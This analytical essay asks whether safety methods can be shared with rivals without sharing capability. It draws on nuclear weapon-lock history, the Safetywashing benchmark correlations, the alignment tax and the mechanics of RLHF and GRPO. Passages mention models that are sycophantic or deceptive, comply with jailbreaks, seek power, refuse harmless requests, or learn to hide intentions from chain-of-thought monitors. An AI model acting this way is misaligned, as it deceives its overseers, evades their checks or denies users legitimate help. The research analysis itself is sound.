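Long contact between scientists seems likely to increase leaks, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Agnew met a Chinese physicist, K.C. Wang, at a banquet in Washington in January 1979. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew replied "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb.

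An invitation to China followed. Agnew agreed to a second visit only if he could see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, and became the first Western visitor to do so. He walked through the tunnels, told his hosts he was interested in geology, and took home rocks for Los Alamos to analyse. American scientists wanted to know about the ground there because it affects the seismic signals from a test, which outsiders use to estimate the size of the explosion. His hosts had agreed to let him take the rocks, but friendly contact between experts had still given the United States information about a rival's weapons programme that it had never been able to get before.

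States have therefore looked for ways to limit what scientists tell each other. In the early 1970s American scientists used a method called negative guidance with France. The French described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the wrong track, without volunteering designs of their own. John Morse, a former American defence official quoted by Ding, thought in 1971 that cooperation with France on nuclear weapon safety was overdue.

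Negative guidance is appealing because it reveals little to a beginner, but it reveals a great deal to a nearly equal rival, the kind of recipient that worries a leader most. If each reply is a plain yes or no, *n* replies can distinguish between at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten replies can distinguish between at most 1,024. A recipient that has no idea where to start will not get far with ten replies, but one that has already narrowed the options to a thousand could use them to find the right one. The clicking dials on Simon's safe pose the same danger.

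Negative guidance also requires the recipient to show its plans to the sender. France could accept that from an ally, but a rival would be much less likely to describe its unfinished warheads to American scientists.

In 1994 the United States and Russia began the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, in which scientists from their nuclear laboratories worked together on protecting warheads and nuclear materials. The two sides agreed on security guidelines in advance and concentrated on procedures and general techniques rather than the designs of particular weapons. The work included a joint project called TOBOS. In a joint project, engineers can demonstrate a technique on something they share instead of on their own country's warheads.

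The Russian case changes how the transfer test should treat joint work. The test counts months of joint work as a warning of leaks, but on Ding's explanation joint work can also build the trust and judgement that prevent them. Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on the rules the two sides have agreed on and how long they have kept to them. Joint work also takes longer. By Ding's dating, the Russian case lasted thirteen years, whereas the United States shared the idea of the early PAL within about two.

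### Politics, law and hidden controls

Politics may instead explain why the United States helped Russia but refused China and Pakistan. In the 1990s Washington had better relations with Russia than with China, and it feared that Russia might lose control of the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. China had crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

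Politics explains those three cases at least as well as technical cooperation does. It explains the Soviet case less well, because the Soviet Union received help during the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. Hostility didn't prevent the disclosure partly because the early PAL was simple and the United States could describe it without a formal agreement.

But a sender that considered only the danger to itself would have made the same four decisions, regardless of complexity or cooperation. In both cases of sharing, the recipient was in Moscow. The Soviet Union and later Russia were the only rivals with enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States, so an accident or unauthorised launch there threatened Americans more than one in China or Pakistan did, and *H* in the rule for sharing was highest for Moscow. The pattern of outcomes can't rule out this explanation, but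 the interviews and archives can help to if they show that officials worried specifically about leaks.

Cooperation also depends on politics. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also ran an exchange, from 1994 to 1999. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs, and this kind of cooperation became politically very damaging. If bad relations prevent both the cooperation and the sharing, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

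Legal restrictions explain less. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts help to countries that it does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, which was an obstacle to helping Pakistan. But it recognises both Russia and China, so it can't explain why the United States treated them differently. American secrecy rules also applied to both, and the government found a way to work within them when it wanted to cooperate with Russia.

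A recipient may also refuse a foreign lock for fear that it contains a backdoor. This fear may explain some of the difficulty with Pakistan, but it can't explain why a sender would decide not to offer a lock. The fear also makes ideas easier to accept than devices, because a state that builds its own lock from a published description knows what is in it.

These explanations are hard to separate with only four cases and one sender. One cell of the table is empty, and classifying a technology as complex or a relationship as robust requires judgment. Participants in secret decisions may also remember them in a way that flatters their own side. A better test would compare different safety features for the same recipient in the same period.

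American cooperation with China offers something close to that. In April 1979 Los Alamos briefed a Chinese delegation on topics including nuclear material protection and reactor safety. During another visit in June, the laboratory took care to keep its guests away from sensitive facilities and classified information. China did not get American warhead locks, but Hecker, who later directed Los Alamos, writes that cooperation with the United States helped it build a modern nuclear regulator and improve the security of its nuclear materials.

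Relations with Beijing therefore allowed some kinds of nuclear safety assistance but not others, and the permitted kinds were further from weapons design. Because the recipient is the same in both cases, this is better evidence that safety methods can be shared without capability than the comparison between Russia and China. It isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of help had different purposes. Safe reactors and well-guarded materials protect the public and prevent theft, while a warhead lock may also affect how a rival deploys its forces.

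Hecker also disputes the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft. He notes that the Soviet Union stopped helping China in the late 1950s, and that China went on to test a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. If he is right about China's ability to innovate, the officials who withheld PALs in the 1990s may have overestimated how much a leak would have helped it, because a secret is less useful to a rival that can work out the answer itself. Hecker spent much of his career in the American weapons complex, so he is not a neutral witness on laboratory cooperation, but the dates of the tests are not in doubt.

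### The version of the premise that survives

The three-point seat belt could be shared without sharing capability, and so could the idea behind the early permissive action link (PAL), a lock against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. This was not true of later PALs or environmental sensing devices (ESDs), so nuclear weapon locks as a class are not a precedent for sharing safety technology without capability. People who cite the PAL are relying on a few disclosures about its first generation.

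The second half of the claim, that the owners could share because of separability, is too strong. Separability does not explain Volvo's decision, since Volvo had no secrets at stake and could just as easily have charged for the belt. It is a reasonable partial explanation for the early PAL, along with the danger that Soviet weapons posed to Americans. The Russian case contradicts the claim that senders share only what is separable, because the United States shared complex technology with the country that had been its main enemy a few years earlier.

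The evidence does suggest that the less a safety method can be separated from capability, the more a sender has to trust the recipient. The United States could use a newspaper or a speech to tell the Soviet Union about a coded switch, with no agreement on secrecy and no reason to think that Soviet officials would be discreet. It could share with Russia some of the more complex technology that was not separable only after relations improved, the two countries agreed on rules and their laboratories had been in contact for years.

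Official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security has broken down, so their situation is now closer to that of 1962 than 1994. An unofficial dialogue that NTI runs with two Chinese organisations has met several times since 2018. Such meetings could convey an idea as simple as the first PAL, much as Pugwash did, but they would be a poor way to teach a method that takes years of joint work to learn.

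## Measuring the overlap between safety and capability in AI models

Before sharing a safety method, AI developers can score the same model with and without it on tests of safety and capability, and see which scores change. This gives them an advantage over the United States, which had no way to test beforehand how much the Soviet Union would gain from hearing about a nuclear lock.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, urged safety researchers to routinely measure how their methods affect general capability as well as safety. In their example, a researcher who wants to make model A safer could turn it into model B, which scores higher on safety and the same on general capability, or into model C, which scores higher on both. Model C's extra capability is a capability externality. Its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more capable model can avoid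 more mistakes but can also do more damage.

Safety and capability affect each other. Pretraining makes a model more accurate and also more robust, so capability work produces some safety as a by-product. RLHF, a safety method, can also make a model more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Anyone sharing safety methods should care mainly about the capability that safety work produces.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how it affects general capability, and to prefer methods that improve the balance between the two. More cautious researchers could look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example was anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model normally sees. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but researchers have also improved it without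 making the models much more accurate.

The term "safety-capabilities ratio" has been used loosely, without a formula. Suppose one method adds 10 points of safety and 2 of capability, and another adds 20 of safety and 16 of capability. The first has the better ratio (5 versus 1.25), but the rule for sharing could still favour the second because it depends on the size of each effect.

### The *Safetywashing* study

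Hendrycks and Mazeika later co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of benchmarks rather than methods. A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The study examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

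The researchers tested 26 chat models, which had been trained to follow instructions, and separately tested 27 base models, which had only been pretrained. All had openly available weights and came from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5. The results describe models from 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable.

To get one capability score per model, Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They first rescaled the results so that every benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, then

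capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Among the chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model.

The last step was to compare the models' capability scores with their scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

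Five imaginary models show how this works.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40 | 70 |
| B | −1 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 1 | 70 | 75 |
| E | 3 | 80 | 50 |

Let *d* be the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on a safety benchmark. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). On truthfulness, only B and C are out of order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On resistance to misuse, they add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. A company could climb the truthfulness ranking just by training a bigger model, but this would not reliably improve its rank on resistance to misuse.

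### What came out high, low and negative

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These are some of the results for chat models, rounded to two decimal places:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
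| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −0.31 |
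| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Seeks less power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The results were similar for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Its correlation with MT-Bench, for example, was 0.80.

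A benchmark's subject poorly predicted whether its scores rose with capability. Of two ethics benchmarks, scores rose with capability on the one that tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, but fell on the one that tests how it behaves in a game. Tests of resistance to deliberate attack also differed. ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure the overlap instead of arguing about it, and asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report it.

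WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that have less of it, so more capable models tend to score worse. Its correlation with capability is −0.89. Ren and colleagues accepted this because nobody can fake progress on WMDP by training a bigger model. But a strong negative correlation links safety scores to capability as closely as a positive one of the same size, so it isn't evidence that the two can be separated.

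Later training also weakened the correlation for human-written jailbreaks, from −0.79 among base models to −0.31 among chat models. A plausible reason is that weak base models often fail to produce anything harmful enough to count, and so look safe, whereas developers have trained chat models of all sizes to refuse. If so, the overlap depends on how developers train their models as well as on what the benchmark measures.

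The study leaves out some methods that a sender might want to share. It does not cover transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because that area had no well-established benchmarks. And because the study scored models, it can't show how safeguards outside a model would affect the owner's capability.

### Newer measurements

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly confirmed these findings with a broader comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that produced usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse on these. The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later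 ones, which makes it less likely that the 2024 result was specific to its time.

The same researchers also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently, so safety doesn't behave like a single quantity with a fixed overlap with capability.

The format of the tests may explain part of the overlap. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. A multiple-choice safety test might track a multiple-choice capability test partly because both reward skill at multiple choice. But format can't explain all the overlap reported in *Safetywashing*, because MT-Bench consists of open conversation and still had a correlation of 0.79.

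The measured overlap also depends on the choice of score and models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When the researchers gave equal weight to success on safe and unsafe records, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 when they measured only how often a model correctly cleared safe records, though it had been 0.85 on that same measure for the first nine models they tried.

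In a small sample, a single model can easily change the correlation. In the imaginary example above, leaving out model A raises the correlation for resistance to misuse from 0 to 0.4.

Wang and colleagues later compared models from the same developer. In two tests of misbehaviour, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on the developer. Some part of how a company trains its models may therefore affect their safety without affecting their capability, and such a method would be a good candidate for sharing. But the comparison included only a few models from each developer, and the tests of knowledge may have missed skills that matter for agents.

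A model can also score well on safety by being useless. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 24 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks measure only safety. Scores on these benchmarks cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A low or negative correlation between safety and capability scores may therefore reflect excessive caution or incompetence in the weaker models rather than a safety property that a developer could share.

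### Why a correlation cannot settle whether to share

A sender needs to know what a particular method would do for the recipient. Suppose a new training method adds 10 points to both the misuse resistance and the capability of all five imaginary models. The models stay in the same order on both scores, so the correlation is still 0, even though anyone who receives the method gets a more capable model. Conversely, a method could add 10 points to every model's truthfulness without raising its capability, and the correlation between the two would remain 0.9.

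Ren and colleagues found this overlap when they studied calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also reflects accuracy. Across chat models, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, so ranking models by Brier score mostly ranks them by accuracy. A measure that leaves out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues accept, though, that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on one model.

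A high correlation is also weak evidence of causation. Companies that can afford more computing power may also employ more safety researchers, so their models could do well on both kinds of test even if neither kind of work helped the other. Any causal link may run only from capability to safety. Even if bigger models avoid more misconceptions, teaching a model to avoid misconceptions may not make it better at programming.

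The correlations may be more useful for deciding which safety problems a sender should help with. A rival whose models are improving will probably make progress on TruthfulQA anyway. It is less likely to make progress on sycophancy, which got worse as the models in the 2024 study became more capable. Ren and colleagues similarly think research should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve on its own.

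None of these figures measures what sharing a method would reveal to a rival. A method for resisting jailbreaks might have no correlation with capability, yet a rival could still learn from it which attacks the sender's model can't withstand. Benchmark scores also don't show what the sender would have to explain or how much the recipient already knows.

### The alignment tax

Testing one model before and after safety training comes closer to what a sender needs. Such a test measures the alignment tax, which some researchers call the safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

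alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

If a model scores 80 before a safety method is applied and 77 after, the tax is 3. If it scores 84 after, the tax is −4, and the model has gained capability. On this definition, a negative tax is a capability externality with the sign reversed.

Some definitions of the tax leave out the possibility of a gain. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, counts only a drop in reasoning performance as a tax, so any gain would appear as no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes the loss as inevitable. That may fit many current methods, including those in *Safety Tax* (2025), where safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. But a sender worried about helping a rival has to look for gains as well as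 losses, and so needs a definition that allows the tax to be negative.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use safety techniques with a low tax, which includes both any loss of capability and the difficulty of implementing the technique. A method that takes months to install may therefore go unused even if it doesn't affect the model's performance. In that case, the sender could help by supplying better tools.

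If a safety method has a negative tax, a rival government or company has a reason to adopt it even if it cares nothing about safety. This makes the method more likely to prevent accidents, but it also means the sender is probably giving away capability.

A negative tax suggests entanglement but doesn't prove it. The recipient may already get the same capability gain from another method. The gain may also come from something incidental in the safety training, such as extra practice at following ordinary instructions. Researchers could check this by training a copy of the model on only that practice. If the copy improved just as much, the sender might be able to leave the practice out and share the rest.

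A tax of zero, the most attractive result for both sides, can hide a transfer of capability because general scores are usually averages. If a method adds 6 points in programming and takes away 6 in translation, the average doesn't change, but a rival that wants better programming and has no use for translation would still gain. Senders should therefore check the score for each skill, especially skills with military or commercial value.

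A developer deciding whether to share a safety method would learn more by testing it on an open-weight model about as capable as the recipient's than on its own best model. The method might add nothing to the developer's best model, because other training has already taught it the same skills, and still improve a weaker model considerably. Even then, the scores would show only what the method does when applied as instructed, not what the recipient's engineers could build once they understood why it works.

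## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and related training methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same procedure whether people prefer an answer because it is safer or because it is more useful. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that developers have used RLHF both to make models better at summarising text and to make them more likely to decline harmful requests. Anyone who teaches a rival to use RLHF to train models to decline harmful requests therefore also teaches it how to make them better at tasks such as summarising.

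RLHF therefore looks like a clear case of a safety method that is hard to share without also sharing capability. But OpenAI described how to do it in 2022, so a developer sharing its work today could give rivals only improvements to RLHF and things used alongside it. Some of these are much easier to separate from capability than RLHF itself.

### How RLHF works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in a training set. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers.

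The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward *r*. They set it up so that the difference between two rewards gives the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other:

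chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and if A's is higher by 2, about 0.88. The chance depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

The researchers trained the reward model with a penalty of −log(*p*) for each comparison, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

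In the last stage the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a language model that chases its score too hard will find answers that score well and read badly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started this stage with. Training tries to maximise the average of

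*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀(*y*|*x*) the probability before this stage began, and β the strength of the penalty.

This objective has a known best solution, which helps to explain what RLHF can and can't add. In the ideal model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β is 1, a model gives a good answer once in 100 attempts and a poor one otherwise, and the good answer's reward is 5 points higher. The odds of a good answer rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, so the model gives it about 60% of the time.

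RLHF arguably draws out abilities a model already has, though the owner hardly cares whether an ability is new or drawn out. It makes good answers more likely, so it does little for a recipient whose model never produces them. It helps most when the recipient's model is already strong, and those recipients are the rivals that a leader worries about most.

Dario Amodei, who led a safety team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has recalled that the team scaled up language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. He agreed when a colleague added that the team also wanted to forecast AI progress. If his memory is right, a safety method's dependence on strong models gave researchers a motive to build more capable ones. Testing one model before and after safety training would miss this effect on capabilities.

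### What it did to performance

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences.

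GPT-3 was trained to continue web pages, but customers wanted it to follow instructions, so much of its knowledge went unused. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, although the smaller model had no more knowledge. It even did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 of the same size. But customers pay for answers they like. By that measure, a company that taught a rival RLHF in 2022 would have improved the rival's product more than a hundredfold increase in model size would have.

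InstructGPT's safety gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on bias. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors who prepared the training data to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. Much of this alignment training therefore taught the model to be useful.

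InstructGPT initially scored lower than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French, a drop known as an alignment tax. The researchers recovered most of the loss by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for still predicting its original training text well, and people liked the answers just as much.

Newer training against specific safety problems affects capability differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested small open models before and after training them against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed level or rose for eight of the ten fixes. Mathematics scores fell for three, by as much as 10 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten,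 by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so any one of these drops could be noise. A drop in all ten is unlikely to be chance, even though the ten fixes shared only five starting models.

How much capability such training conveys depends heavily on what it rewards, since InstructGPT got better at following instructions and these models got worse at it. The safety training in *Safety Tax* also made reasoning models worse at reasoning. A developer can do the two kinds of training separately. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, then used RLHF again to make it harmless. An outside tester who tried the version in between found that it would help with anything and once suggested assassinating named AI leaders. A sender that could share only what it had learned from the second round would give away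 much less capability than one that shared both.

### Did RLHF research speed up AI?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solutions and seen how they fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgements.

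He accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable but thought it had sped up progress very little, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and other companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought holding it back would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He guessed that his own work in those years had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

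He published this two months after ChatGPT's release, and a critic commenting on the post found the argument baffling. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had made the chatbot controllable enough to release, when earlier chatbots had failed by saying offensive things. According to the critic, ChatGPT had then set off a race between Google and Microsoft and increased investment in AI by something like $10 billion.

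Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public was discovering several years of progress at once. He argued that a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. Part of the disagreement disappeared once he and his critic compared definitions. The critic was counting all AI spending, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to believe that ChatGPT had raised that by 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release sped up progress by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen.

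Microsoft's Bing chatbot then behaved so erratically in public that the critic called it commercially unviable and took it as evidence of what happens without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models that also lacked RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way it did. Everyone involved was guessing at how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

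The estimates are also guesses, and some come from a man assessing his own career. Still, the two sides differed mainly over how much sooner RLHF had made AI profitable. Guest and colleagues explain that a more useful model earns more money for the next training run and can also help with the research. A company that shared an improvement to RLHF might therefore help pay for a rival's next model, even if the improvement gave the rival's current model no new abilities.

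Christiano's point that others would have done it anyway is stronger when applied to sharing a method than to inventing one. An inventor can't be sure when somebody else would have found the method, but someone sharing it can often check whether the recipient already has it.

### The same machinery with checkable answers

RLHF relies on people because no simple program can assess whether an essay is good. For tasks where a program can check the result, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code that passes tests, developers can replace the reward model with that check and keep most of the rest of the method.

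DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a widely used way of doing this in 2024, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

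Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As with RLHF, the starting model must already succeed occasionally.

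PPO needs an additional network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. Both limit how far each update can move the model, and DeepSeek's published version of GRPO also penalizes drift from a reference model. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. In an experimental version trained without human feedback, the share of correct answers on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

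RLHF therefore fails the knowledge test as well as the performance test. A team that can sample answers, score them, update a large model without damaging it and control how far it drifts has most of what it needs to train a reasoning model. But a Chinese company published its technique, so Western developers could read it. An American sender that kept its basic reinforcement learning method from China in 2026 would be withholding something Chinese researchers had helped develop.

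### What a sender could still share

Developers use the name RLHF for a package of at least five parts, and the results of the five tests differ widely between them. For a fully separable part, the answers would be no, no, no, yes and yes.

| Part | Performance: adds capability? | Knowledge: helps build stronger systems? | Exposure: reveals the sender's design? | Transfer: possible without close contact? | Removal: can the owner take it off? |
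|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation code | Yes | Yes, but rivals have the basics | Slightly | Yes | Only by retraining |
| Preference data | Yes for helpfulness, little for refusals | Yes for helpfulness | Yes | Yes | Only by retraining |
| Written specification | Little | Little | Little | Yes | Only by retraining |
| Training know-how | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Only by retraining |
| Rules of restraint | No | Little | Slightly | Yes | Yes, at any time |

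Most of the parts fail the removal test because their effects end up in the weights. The owner can return to a copy of the model from before the training, but can't remove the new behaviour from the trained model.

Sharing the optimisation code gives away less capability than it once did because rivals already have working versions. Sharing a much more efficient version would still give away capability, since the same code works equally well for training a model to refuse to design weapons and for training it to design better ones.

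Preference data is harder to replace. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. People preferred InstructGPT to a baseline model 73% of the time, but preferred the models trained on public tasks to the same baseline only 27% and 30% of the time. The public tasks were mostly ones that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two uses made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A rival that received the preference data would learn what the customers wanted and what a good answer looked like. It might also receive the customers' private information unless the sender removed it.

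Data about refusals is more promising. If people preferred a polite refusal over instructions for making a nerve agent, that pair of answers teaches a model almost nothing commercially useful. But the rejected answer may contain the instructions, and the choice of requests shows what the sender worries about. A malicious recipient could also swap the preferred and rejected answers and train a model to comply. A sender could reduce these dangers by sharing only the requests and the refusals, but that data would be less useful for training a reward model.

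A written specification describes how a model should behave, for example when it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, first published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. It then judges pairs of answers by the same principles, providing comparisons that people would otherwise have to make. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall the relevant parts of its safety policies and reason about them before answering. Both companies publish specifications for their models, so a rival can already copy the text.

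The text of a constitution can be shared almost entirely without sharing capability, but the method for training a model to follow it is harder to separate. A method that makes a model follow one set of principles faithfully will usually make it follow a different set. If the actor that controls an AI system wants to misuse it, better alignment makes the misuse easier, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. A government that wanted an AI censor could take the training method of a company in a democracy and write its own constitution. A state worried about deliberate misuse by a rival therefore has more reason to fear sharing these methods than one worried only about accidents.

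Know-how consists of the many small decisions that make training work. When the OpenAI researchers shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted, fitting its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing the comparisons from each prompt as a group. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. They also kept training on the example answers long after they would have stopped by the usual measure, because people's ratings continued to improve. These lessons became explicit knowledge once they were in a paper. Before that, a rival would have had to work with the team or make the same mistakes to learn them. Nearly every such lesson is as useful for training a more capable model as a safer one.

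Rules that tell developers what not to do are the easiest part to share. One such rule is OpenAI's September 2026 practice of hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. If a grader penalises bad intentions in that text, the model may learn to omit them but still act on them, and the people who monitor it would lose a valuable warning. Hiding the text from the grader reduces the direct pressure on the model to disguise it.

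A sender can explain this rule in a sentence, much as the United States shared the idea of a coded lock in a speech. The rule doesn't make a model more capable and may reduce its performance, because the developer gives up a source of feedback. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a recipient follows it. A developer in a hurry could drop it for one training run without leaving clear evidence in the finished model.

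### When a capable model produces the safety methods

Sharing becomes more complicated if AI systems do the alignment research. Chen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, studied ten failures. For each one, five agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, with about half an hour on a single chip for each attempt. They could see one another's results but not the test questions.

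The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also improved results on a test the agents had not been working towards. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

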